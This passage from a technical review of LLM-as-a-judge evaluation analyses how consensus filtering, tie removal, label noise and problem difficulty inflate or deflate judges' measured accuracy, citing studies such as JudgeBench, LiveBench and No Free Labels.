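A good record of what researchers discarded can help readers put an upper limit on how much those choices affected the results. Goloburda and colleagues began with 592 questions and wrote three versions of each, one for each question type. If annotators rejected any version, the researchers dropped all three. Annotators rejected questions that were, for instance, too unclear to repair or too generic to be made ambiguous in a useful way. This removed 9% of the questions and left 539 sets of three.

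If the judge agreed with people 98% of the time on the questions that remained and only guessed on the 9% that were dropped, its agreement on the single-answer versions of all 592 questions would be 0.91 × 98 + 0.09 × 50, or about 94%. The exclusions could therefore make the 98% up to 4 points too high if the judge did at least as well as guessing on the dropped questions, and would not inflate it at all if the judge did equally well on them. The annotators also edited 67 of the single-answer questions to make them clearer, and the calculation ignores any effect of those edits.

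Most descriptions of gold sets don't give enough information to estimate how far the set misstates an evaluator's accuracy. Gold items that must have clear answers are probably easier than the target cases, while items in a deliberately hard set such as JudgeBench will often be harder. Requiring clear answers could overstate accuracy by one point or by twenty, depending on the share of cases excluded and the evaluator's accuracy on them. Neither healthcare review compares the difficulty of the validation cases with that of the cases the judges later graded.

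## What is lost when items without consensus are removed

Researchers can measure how much consensus filtering raises an evaluator's score if they keep every annotator's verdict, not just the final label. Much of the evidence concerns classifiers, which sort items into fixed categories, rather than LLM judges.

### Removing items and settling labels

Some ways of handling disagreement remove the item. Others keep it and only decide which label it gets.

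| Rule | What happens to a disputed item | Removes items? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement threshold | It goes if too few annotators gave the same label | Yes |
| Dropping ties | It goes if someone rated the two answers equal | Yes |
| Limit on rating gaps | It goes if the annotators' scores are too far apart | Yes |
| Majority vote | It gets the most common label | No |
| Adjudication | Another person, or a discussion, decides the label | Not usually |

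Majority vote and adjudication preserve the mix of easy and hard cases. But unless the builders publish the individual votes, nobody can tell which items were disputed.

The strictest threshold is unanimity. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) used it to select gold items for checking crowd workers who labelled tweets. Three linguists labelled a pool of tweets, and only those on which all three agreed became gold items. The researchers then discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 70% of the gold items right. This removed careless workers, but it could not show how well the others would do on tweets that divide linguists.

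Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) built KUDGE, a test of LLM judges in Korean and English, in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*. Two annotators scored each Korean answer from 1 to 5. In about 84% of cases their scores differed by no more than a point, and the researchers averaged those scores and excluded the other answers. Some of the excluded scores were probably careless, since wide gaps often came from annotators who had rushed or had taken more than 1,000 seconds.

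Judges then chose the better answer from each pair. The better answer had to score above 3 and the worse one 2 or less, so the two were always at least 1.5 points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, chose correctly in 89% of these pairs, but that result is little guide to how it would do when the answers are closer in quality.

### Offensive tweets

In their main experiment, Leonardelli and colleagues measured how well classifiers do at each level of annotator agreement. Five American crowd workers labelled each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election or Black Lives Matter as offensive or not offensive. All five agreed on 42% of the tweets, four agreed on 29%, and the remaining 28% split three to two. Split votes are common because the researchers oversampled tweets on which a group of classifiers disagreed.

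They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on tweets with different levels of agreement and tested it on each level separately. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tweets that are offensive) and sensitivity (the share of offensive tweets that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training tweets | Tested on 5–0 votes | Tested on 4–1 votes | Tested on 3–2 votes |
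|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 and 4–1 votes (1,800 tweets) | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| 5–0 votes (900 tweets) | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 votes (900 tweets) | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

All three classifiers did worse as annotator agreement fell. Training on tweets with split votes hardly helped on such tweets, and it made the classifier much worse on the clear cases. Someone who tested the best classifier only on unanimous tweets would report a score of 0.860 and miss the drop to 0.574 at lower agreement.

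Part of that drop comes from the labels. Suppose people in general divide 60 to 40 over whether a tweet is offensive. When a panel of five splits three to two on such a tweet, its majority will match the general majority only 60% of the time. A classifier that always predicted the general majority's view would still be marked wrong on 40% of these tweets.

The labels on split tweets still carried some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues replaced them with random labels before training a classifier, its F1 across all the test tweets fell from 0.639 to 0.505. They also read the tweets and found that many lacked context, such as whom a pronoun referred to, while others were rhetorical questions or general expressions of anger. In these cases the annotators seem to have disagreed because the tweets were ambiguous.

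Split votes matter less in a benchmark that contains few of them. In OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive language, most entries for English tweets had an F1 above 0.90. Researchers had five people relabel 1,173 of the test tweets, then scored 81 of the entries at each level of agreement.

| Votes | Share of tweets | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 76% | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 15% | 0.817 |
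| 3–2 | 10% | 0.656 |

Weighting the F1 scores by these shares gives about 0.88, although F1 scores do not average exactly as accuracies do. Keeping only the unanimous tweets would therefore raise the average entry's score by about 0.04. With the mix of votes in the researchers' own collection, the same filter would raise it by about 0.10.

Leonardelli and colleagues want test sets to include more disputed tweets. But they estimate that only about 12% of the roughly 400,000 tweets they originally collected would split annotators three to two, which is close to the 10% in OffensEval. A test set with a much larger share of them would understate accuracy on ordinary tweets unless someone reweighted the results.

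### Partly hidden pedestrians

A filter may remove one kind of case more than others. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, studied software that finds pedestrians in street photographs taken from a vehicle. They gave each object an ambiguity score based on how annotators would answer when asked if it was a human being:

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u) × |2y − 1|

Here u is the share of annotators who can't tell, and y is the share of "yes" answers among the rest. If six of ten annotators answer "yes", two answer "no" and two can't tell, y is 0.75 and the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

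The researchers trained one detector on all the data and another on data without objects that scored 0.65 or more for ambiguity. They tested both on the full test set and on versions without the more ambiguous objects. Both detectors did better on every measure when the test set excluded ambiguous objects. Removing these objects from the training data also helped in most conditions, mainly because the detector raised fewer false alarms. But the detector trained on all the data was better at detecting people who were largely hidden.

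Ambiguous objects were often people hidden behind something else, so the filter removed hidden people disproportionately. A detector's score on the filtered test set would therefore be weak evidence of how well it detects someone half hidden by a parked car. Many of these cases also have a definite answer, even though the photograph may not show it. Other frames from the same journey might show whether a blurred shape was a person.

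The ambiguity scores came from a model that predicts how annotators would vote, because the original data had only one label per object. The size of the effect could differ with real votes.

### Ties in an early test of LLM judges

An experiment from 2023, now mainly of historical interest, shows how much ties can matter. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbots' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench. They could prefer either answer or call a tie. These are the results for the first part of each question, with the number of votes in brackets:

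| | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people agree | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two people agree | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Agreement from guessing | 33% | 50% |

The paper's main claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time, excludes ties. Excluding them raises agreement partly because a guess is more likely to match with two options than with three. But agreement also rises, from 0.49 to 0.70, after a correction for chance similar to the one in kappa. The difference between the two columns implies that GPT-4 and people agreed on only about a third of the 484 votes that the second column leaves out.

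GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. Dropping ties therefore also removed the cases in which GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent. Medical researchers do something similar when they discard scans that gave unclear results.

Filtering out ties also made different judges look more alike. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time and an early version of Claude 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 84%. Claude's judgments had produced more ties, so the filter left only 1,475 of its 3,062 votes, compared with 1,944 of GPT-4's 3,066.

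Dropping ties from the MT-Bench votes did not remove all the close comparisons. In the remaining votes, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were similar in quality, and nearly always when one was much better.

### Filtering compared with doubtful labels

Keeping disputed items means accepting that some of their labels will be wrong. An invented example compares the error from those labels with the error from removing the items. Annotators agree on 800 of a set's 1,000 yes-or-no items and disagree on the other 200. The evaluator gets 92% of the agreed items right and 60% of the disputed ones, so its true accuracy is (736 + 120) / 1,000, or 85.6%.

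If the builders remove the disputed items, they will report 92%, which is 6.4 points too high. Suppose instead they keep those items and the majority label is wrong on 20% of them, independently of the evaluator's mistakes. The evaluator is scored as correct when its verdict and the label are both right or both wrong, which happens on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the disputed items. The reported accuracy is then 84.8%, only 0.8 points too low.

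The assumed 20% is close to a rough estimate from OffensEval. The new annotators split three to two on 113 tweets, and on about 37 of these their majority label differed from the official one. If both sets of labels were wrong equally often and independently, each would be wrong on about 21% of the 113.

Evaluators and annotators may not make independent mistakes. If the evaluator gave the same wrong answer as the annotators on all 40 mislabelled items, its reported accuracy would be 89.6%. If it were right on all 40, those answers would be marked wrong and its reported accuracy would be 81.6%. Both figures are 4 points from its true accuracy, so keeping the items still gives a closer estimate than filtering them out in this example.

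Filtering does better when the disputed items are not much harder for the evaluator. Let A be its accuracy on agreed items, a its accuracy on disputed ones, and e the share of disputed items with wrong labels. With independent mistakes, and with a between 50% and A, filtering gives the smaller error when

A − a < e × (2a − 1)

If the evaluator in the example were right on 88% of disputed items, its true accuracy would be 91.2%. Removing those items would overstate its accuracy by 0.8 points, while keeping them with the same doubtful labels would understate it by about 3 points.

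Wrong labels also shrink the measured difference between evaluators. With 20% of labels wrong, a 10-point difference on disputed items becomes 6 points, because independent label errors at rate e multiply the difference by 1 − 2e. This is a good reason to filter when two evaluators differ mainly on the agreed items, where the labels are reliable, but if they differ mainly on the disputed items, filtering removes nearly all of the difference.

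### Items with no single right answer

Every disputed item in the example had a right answer, but not all disputed items do. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons why an item may lack one. The item can be ambiguous, because the instruction gives too little context to show what the speaker meant, or vague, because it relies on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

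Builders have good reason to leave items without consensus out of an accuracy score, since there is no right answer to mark them against. If 100 of the 200 disputed items had no right answer, accuracy would be defined only for the other 900 items. If the evaluator got 60% of the remaining 100 disputed items right, its accuracy on those 900 would be 88.4%. Removing all 200 disputed items would then overstate accuracy by 3.6 points instead of 6.4.

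Builders can also keep these items and change the scoring. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) object that majority voting imposes a consensus where none exists. Their method, CrowdTruth, scores each label by dividing its votes by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. In their example, ten people described a sound in their own words. Five wrote "animal", three "dog barking", two "walking", one "echo" and one "loud". A majority vote would accept only "animal". CrowdTruth gives "animal" 0.79 and "dog barking" 0.47, so an evaluator that answered "dog barking" could get partial credit.

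Even the full distribution of votes can be misleading if each person had to choose one label. Suppose 60 out of 100 people call a comment "not toxic" and 40 call it "toxic". If none of the 60 would accept "toxic", then 40% of people find that label reasonable. If half of the 60 thought either label was reasonable, then 70% do. The votes are the same in both cases, but a website that removes comments when at least half of people would accept the label "toxic" should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

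Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, recommend asking people to mark every label they find reasonable, which they call a response set. They tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a judge by its agreement with single-choice ratings sometimes meant picking one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. They attribute the problem to differences in how people and models choose when more than one label seems reasonable. For example, if "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a comment, people may tend to pick "not toxic" and a model "toxic". The two will then seem to disagree even though they would mark the same response set.

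An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, includes simulations relevant to the choice between filtering items and accepting noisy labels. Rater errors, even at a rate of 30%, usually affected the choice of judge less than forcing raters to choose one label did. The researchers explain that these errors have a limited effect on rankings because every judge is compared with the same flawed ratings. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing the measure of agreement. When raters had a "maybe" option for items where both answers seemed reasonable, one rating per item worked as well as three without that option.

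A case study in the same version shows the risk of guessing at response sets. Five models judged whether online comments were toxic, but the dataset recorded only one choice per person, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 30%, the judge chosen by ordinary agreement matched people's keep-or-remove decisions on 55% of comments, while the best judge matched them on 84%. When they assumed none, ordinary agreement led to the best judge, which matched people on 61% of comments, while the judge chosen by a measure based on response sets matched them on only 6%. Response sets are therefore most useful when builders collect them directly from annotators.

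### When annotators agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement among annotators does not identify every hard item, because they can all make the same mistake. Suppose that, on some items, 70% of annotators choose the same wrong answer and the rest choose the right one. A panel of five will unanimously choose the wrong answer on about 17% of these items and the right answer on only 0.2%. If the builders keep only unanimous items, nearly all the surviving items of this kind will have a wrong answer key. If instead half of annotators get an item right, the panel will disagree about 94% of the time, and the filter will remove the item when it does. The filter thus removes many moderately hard items but keeps some of the most misleading ones, and an evaluator that answers those correctly will be marked wrong.

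OffensEval provides some evidence that agreement does not guarantee a correct label. The new majority label differed from the official one on 75 of the 1,173 tweets. At least four of the five annotators agreed on about half of those 75, which is roughly 3.5% of all tweets with that much agreement. The comparison does not show which label was right, but one of the two must be wrong if each tweet has a single right answer. Expert-written tests can also have errors in their answer keys.

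Agreement among models can be an even weaker guide. Leonardelli and colleagues had five classifiers label tweets to help choose which ones people would annotate in their main experiment. All five classifiers called 2,097 of the selected tweets offensive, but most of the human annotators judged 648 of those (31%) not offensive, and for 144 tweets all five annotators did. The classifiers were versions of the same model with largely the same training data, so they often made the same mistakes. A gold set that keeps only items on which several similar language models agree could contain wrong labels for the same reason.

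## Experiments on whether language models can judge what they cannot solve

An LLM judge without a reference answer has to work out the right answer itself or find a flaw in the answer it is marking. If it can do this only for problems it can solve, a gold set made up of those problems will overstate its accuracy. Researchers have tested for this by having the same model solve problems and judge answers to them. Most of these experiments used models from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models have since been tested as judges on one of the test sets.

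### Marking competition problems and logic puzzles

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024), in *LiveBench*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark answers to questions from three school mathematics competitions and to zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out which person has which nationality, food or hobby. The answers came from GPT-4 Turbo itself and from Claude 3 Opus. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo's own answers:

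| Questions | Answers that were correct | Answers the judge accepted | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 (American competition) | 54% | 64% | 38% |
| AIME (for top scorers on the AMC) | 14% | 36% | 21% |
| Senior Mathematical Challenge (British) | 71% | 59% | 35% |
| Zebra puzzles | 38% | 68% | 42% |

On Claude's answers, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 10% on the AIME to 46% on the zebra puzzles. The AIME had the lowest error rates, although it is a harder competition than the AMC. But almost all the AIME answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have made even fewer errors.

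The three percentages in each row are enough to separate the two kinds of error. As a share of all answers,

wrong answers accepted = (wrong verdicts + answers accepted − answers correct) / 2

For the zebra puzzles, this is (42 + 68 − 38) / 2 = 36%, which leaves 6% for correct answers rejected. Doing the same for every set and adding up the results gives:

| Answers written by | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
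|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48 of 62 (77%) | 45 of 83 (54%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34 of 57 (60%) | 61 of 88 (69%) |

When GPT-4 Turbo graded its own answers, its verdicts were right 77% of the time on questions it had answered correctly and 54% of the time on questions it had answered incorrectly, which is barely better than chance.

However, a judge that was simply more lenient towards its own answers would produce the same pattern. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 59% of its own answers and 42% of Claude's, although the two models had answered about equally well. On Claude's answers, it was better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting correct ones. Some of the gap between 77% and 54% is therefore probably because GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own answers or repeated the same mistakes when checking them. White and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that the judge might do better with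 a prompt written for this kind of marking.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, found a similar pattern in open models. Their judges saw two answers to a mathematics problem and had to decide whether the first, the second, both or neither was right. The four best judges were correct more than 95% of the time when both answers were right, but all of them had the most trouble when both were wrong. This could also reflect a tendency to call answers right, because a judge that always said "both right" would score 100% in the first situation and zero in the second.

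When exactly one answer was right, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model had written it. Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the right answer came from the stronger model, but was often below 20%, worse than guessing, when it came from the weaker one. The judges seem to have responded partly to style, since Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features such as common sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. If stronger models wrote most of the right answers in a gold set, the set would overstate how often such a judge notices a strong model's mistakes.

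### Pairs of answers from one model

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) reduced the influence of style by taking both answers in each pair from the same model. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and marked its answers against the known solution. They discarded questions that it always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o mini checked the marking so that an answer would not count as wrong just because of its format. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

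Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, with their order reversed the second time. Tan and colleagues counted its verdict as correct if it chose the right answer both times, or chose it once and called a tie the other time. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with one that told it to write its own answer first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%. The best model, o3-mini, scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest.

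The pairs were unusually hard for GPT-4o because they came from questions it answered inconsistently. To measure this effect, the researchers built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

| Judge | Pairs from GPT-4o | Pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude's answers were harder for both models to judge, but Claude's score fell by 19.5 points and GPT-4o's by only 2.7. If judging their own answers lowers both models' scores equally, it lowers them by half the difference between those falls, or about 8 points. GPT-4o's score on the main set therefore probably understates how well it would judge another model's answers to equally hard questions.

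### What a guessing judge would score

Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, and treat 50% as the score for guessing. That would be right for a single verdict on each pair. Under their two-order rule, the score of a judge that knows nothing depends on how it chooses:

| How the judge chooses | Score |
|---|---|
| Always picks the answer shown first | 0% |
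| Guesses between the two answers afresh each time | 25% |
| Guesses afresh between the two answers and a tie | 33% |
| Always picks the same answer in both orders, for an irrelevant reason | 50% |

If a judge recognises the right answer in a share k of the pairs and guesses independently on each of the two verdicts for the rest, it will score k + (1 − k) / 4. GPT-4o's score of 50.9% would then put k at about 34%. With only one verdict per pair, it would be right on that 34% plus half of the other 66%, or about 67%.

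Later results support this estimate. *Reliability without Validity* reports JudgeBench results with one verdict per pair, and GPT-4o judged 66.7% of the pairs correctly. For GPT-4o mini, the same calculation predicts 66.7% from its two-order score of 50.0%, and the model scored 67.6%. The prompts were different, so the close match is partly luck. But a judge that only guessed would almost never reach 67% on 350 pairs, so GPT-4o was a poor judge of these pairs but clearly better than chance.

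On the programming pairs, some other judges did about as well as guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 26.2%, about what it would get by guessing anew for each order of the two answers. Reward models score each answer separately, so the order doesn't matter and guessing would give 50%. Four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

The different scores for guessing also affect comparisons between judges and reward models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best reward model both scored 64.3% overall, but Claude would score about 76% with one verdict per pair. Tan and colleagues also report that a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while the ordinary version scored 40.9% as a judge. With one verdict per pair, the ordinary version would score about 61%, so most of the difference may come from the scoring rule.

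### Easier sets and newer judges

JudgeBench and RewardBench can be compared more fairly for reward models because guessing gives 50% on both. The best reward models reached 97% on RewardBench's reasoning items, where the task is to pick the correct mathematical proof or the program without a bug, but the best on JudgeBench reached 64%. Someone who relied on the RewardBench result would therefore overestimate accuracy on the harder JudgeBench pairs by more than 30 percentage points.

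Tan and colleagues suggest that reward models may have trained on material from RewardBench's sources. Its mathematics items come from PRM800K, which developers often use to train reward models. If so, 97% overstates the models' accuracy even on new items that are just as easy, and difficulty explains only part of the fall to 64%. But the accuracy of GPT-4o, a general model rather than a reward model trained on such collections, also fell, from 88.3% on the whole of RewardBench to 66.7% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o may have seen some of the material too, but the similar pattern makes it less likely that leakage explains the reward models' whole drop.

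The newest models in *Reliability without Validity* date from early 2026, and for the best of them the drop has disappeared:

| Judge | Released | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 90.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 95.6% | 96.4% |

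All eight judges released in 2026 scored between 90% and 96% on RewardBench, but their JudgeBench scores ranged from 70% to 96%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost equal scores on RewardBench but differed by 14 points on JudgeBench.

MT-Bench, whose labels are human preferences, is an even worse predictor of JudgeBench scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher than GPT-oss 120B on MT-Bench (84.1% against 83.3%) but much lower on JudgeBench (66.4% against 85.4%). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on MT-Bench (84.9%) than on JudgeBench, although MT-Bench is supposed to be easier. MT-Bench's human raters disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

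The highest JudgeBench figures may be a few points too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy of 96.4% would give a kappa of 0.93 if the two verdicts were equally common, but its kappa was 0.84, which would correspond to 92% accuracy. The accuracy figures may leave out some verdicts, such as ties. JudgeBench has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it, just as reward models may have been trained on parts of RewardBench.

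Even so, the newer results supersede White and colleagues' conclusion that LLM judges are unsuitable for hard mathematics and logic. JudgeBench's 154 reasoning and mathematics pairs use questions from LiveBench. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 92% of all 350 pairs, it made about 28 mistakes. Even if all 28 were among the LiveBench pairs, it was right on more than 80% of those. Choosing between two answers is easier than grading a single answer, but this is a large improvement on GPT-4 Turbo's performance.

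The 2026 scores don't show whether a model can judge what it cannot solve, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 may be able to solve nearly all of the questions. The researchers did not ask the judges to answer the questions themselves. JudgeBench contains questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong, but a test of the newer judges would need questions that those judges get wrong.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

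Many problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, as White and colleagues acknowledge, so there is good reason to expect judges to do better than solvers. Anyone can check a completed zebra puzzle, for example, by comparing the arrangement with the clues one by one. But LiveBench's puzzles ask for a single detail, such as the hobby of the Thai person. Unless the answer sets out the whole arrangement, the judge has to solve the puzzle to check that detail.

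JudgeBench allows a more direct comparison because Tan and colleagues also had four of the judges answer the questions. The overall scores for solving and judging were close: GPT-4o scored 54.6% on solving and 56.6% on judging, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6% and 64.3%, Llama 3.1 405B 57.7% and 56.9%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro 40.3% and 47.1%. They conclude that a model's ability to judge answers is closely related to its ability to solve the problems.

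The models ranked in the same order on both tasks, but a ranking of only four models is weak evidence of a relationship. The closeness of the percentages is even weaker evidence, because the judging scores would be higher with one verdict per pair. The mathematics and programming results below include an estimate of that higher score, calculated as before.

| Model | Mathematics: solving | Judging, both orders | Judging, one order (estimate) |
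|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% | 75.0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% | 66.1% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.9% | 69.6% | 80% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% | 64.3% | 76% |

| Model | Programming: solving | Judging, both orders | Judging, one order (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 59.5% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1% | 64.3% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 66.7% | 50.0% | 67% |
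| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.3% | 26.2% | 51% |

(The published table gives Llama's solving score in mathematics as 63.3%, which is impossible with 56 questions. It fits the 98 reasoning questions, so the two scores seem to have changed places.)

In mathematics, all four models did better as judges than as solvers, even under the stricter rule. The advantage was clearest for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and was only three questions for Claude and one for Llama. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in mathematics are relatively easy to spot. The format may also help, because a judge that can rule out one of two answers doesn't need to find the solution. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't do this when it marked answers for LiveBench, because it was given only one answer at a time.

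In programming, by contrast, none of the four models would do clearly better as a judge than as a solver, and two would do much worse, even with one verdict per pair, where guessing scores 50%. The judge has to trace what each program does, and models that reason at length were much better at this. At its three reasoning settings, o3-mini scored 83%, 93% and 100% on the programming pairs. It may also have been able to solve most of these problems, but Tan and colleagues did not test it as a solver.

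Stephan and colleagues compared two ways of using a third model after two models had answered a mathematics problem. The third model could judge between the two answers, or it could solve the problem itself and have its answer counted in a majority vote. For these models, voting produced better answers than judging.

The AIME results in LiveBench are more favourable to checking. GPT-4 Turbo solved only four of the AIME questions, yet it rejected 42 of the 51 wrong answers and accepted all six correct ones. It may have done this without finding any errors. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a judge that attempts the problem and gets it wrong will usually reach a different number from the one it is marking. It will then reject that answer, which is the right verdict if the answer is also wrong. It would also reject correct answers to questions it can't solve, but Claude gave only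 two correct answers to test this on.

A judge that rejects every answer it can't reproduce could still score well on a gold set in which most answers are wrong. It will make many more mistakes if a stronger model later supplies mostly correct answers.

### Questions the judge could and could not answer

A judge's average score on a whole set doesn't show whether its mistakes fall on the questions it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked this separately for each question. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer as correct, incorrect or unsure, counting an answer as incorrect if any part was wrong.

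Five of the models, all from 2024, then acted as judges. People had also marked the judges' own answers, so the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. The table shows the judges' agreement (kappa) with the human marks on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference answer shown to the judge | Judge could answer the question | Judge could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
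| Written by a person | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Taken from another question | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Written by a person, then altered to be wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

If correct and incorrect verdicts were equally common, kappas of 0.56 and 0.22 would mean agreement on 78% and 61% of answers. The judges were therefore only somewhat better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. The margin of error for the 0.22 is about 0.09, so that result is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

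The judges' inability to answer the question may not explain the whole gap between 0.56 and 0.22. The table covers only questions that GPT-4o got right, so the second column can contain only the other four judges, which were generally weaker. The questions they failed may also have been harder to mark for other reasons. This would explain why a gap remained (0.74 versus 0.57) even when the judges had a correct reference answer.

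A correct reference answer helped most where the judges could not answer the question, raising kappa by 0.35 compared with 0.18 where they could. With a reference, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, could agree with the human marks more closely than GPT-4o did without one. Verified answers from GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human-written references, which suggests that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it.

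Judges did worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. On questions they could answer themselves, a wrong reference lowered kappa from 0.56 to 0.22, so they often followed it anyway. A model's own answer is a risky reference for the same reason. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa for choosing between two answers fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when its own answer served as the reference. Reference answers in published tests can also be wrong, and Krumdick and colleagues had to correct 15 of the 40 they took from MT-Bench. Good references are also slow to produce. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write and verify.

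All these figures exclude the 14% of answers on which the human markers reached no consensus or were mostly unsure. Excluding them probably raised agreement.

A team that validates a judge on questions the judge can answer, and shows it the reference answers, could measure a kappa of 0.74. The team might then use the judge without reference answers on questions it can't answer, where kappa would be 0.22. If the verdicts are equally common, agreement would fall from 87% to 61%. Adding harder questions to the gold set would reveal only part of this fall unless the team also withheld the reference answers.

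## Experiments that vary problem difficulty and answer quality

A judge can fail because a problem is hard to solve or because a wrong answer is convincing. JudgeBench and similar tests do not vary these two factors separately. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied them separately in *Variation in Verification* by having 15 models answer the same problems and then judge one another's answers.

The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Twelve benchmarks provided 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 multiple-choice questions that require reasoning in ordinary language.

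Each model attempted every problem 64 times. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as the average success rate:

d(x) = (p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p₁₅(x)) / 15

Here p₁(x) is the share of the first model's 64 attempts at problem x that were correct, and the other terms are defined the same way for the other models. A low value means a hard problem. Each judge was given eight answers per problem from each model, four right and four wrong where possible. It had no reference answer and wrote out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each answer. The difficulty measure is based on attempts to solve the problems, not on the judges' mistakes, so harder problems are not by definition the ones judges get wrong more often.

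### Correct answers to hard problems

Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. As the problems got easier, judges accepted a larger share of the correct answers (sensitivity), in all three subject areas and across model families. The share of wrong answers they rejected (specificity) showed no steady trend.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, reports that 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest group of this experiment were rejected, against 0.6% in the easiest. These figures are probably for GPT-4o, whose false rejections Zhou and colleagues examined in detail. A gold set drawn from the easiest group would give a sensitivity of 99%, compared with 51% on the hardest group.

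Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A judge whose own solution is wrong will then reject a correct answer because the two don't match. To measure how often this happens, they had GPT-4.1 mini read GPT-4o's reasoning on 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group. In the hard set, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

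That leaves most of the false rejections unexplained, and some of them may have been reasonable. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if its final result matches the answer key, even if the reasoning is bad. When few models can solve a multiple-choice question, many of the correct answers to it will be lucky guesses. A judge told to look for mistakes may reject a lucky guess for its faulty reasoning. But sensitivity also fell in mathematics, where the final result is much harder to guess, so lucky guesses cannot explain the whole pattern.

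The trends also held with a measure of difficulty that needs no answer key. For this measure, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempted each problem eight times. If p_j is the share of attempts that gave answer j, then

difficulty = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 8

The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they all differ. If four agree and the other four are all different, it is 0.67. Anyone can calculate this score for target cases that have no recorded answers, which would help estimate their case mix. However, a problem will score as easy if the model keeps making the same mistake.

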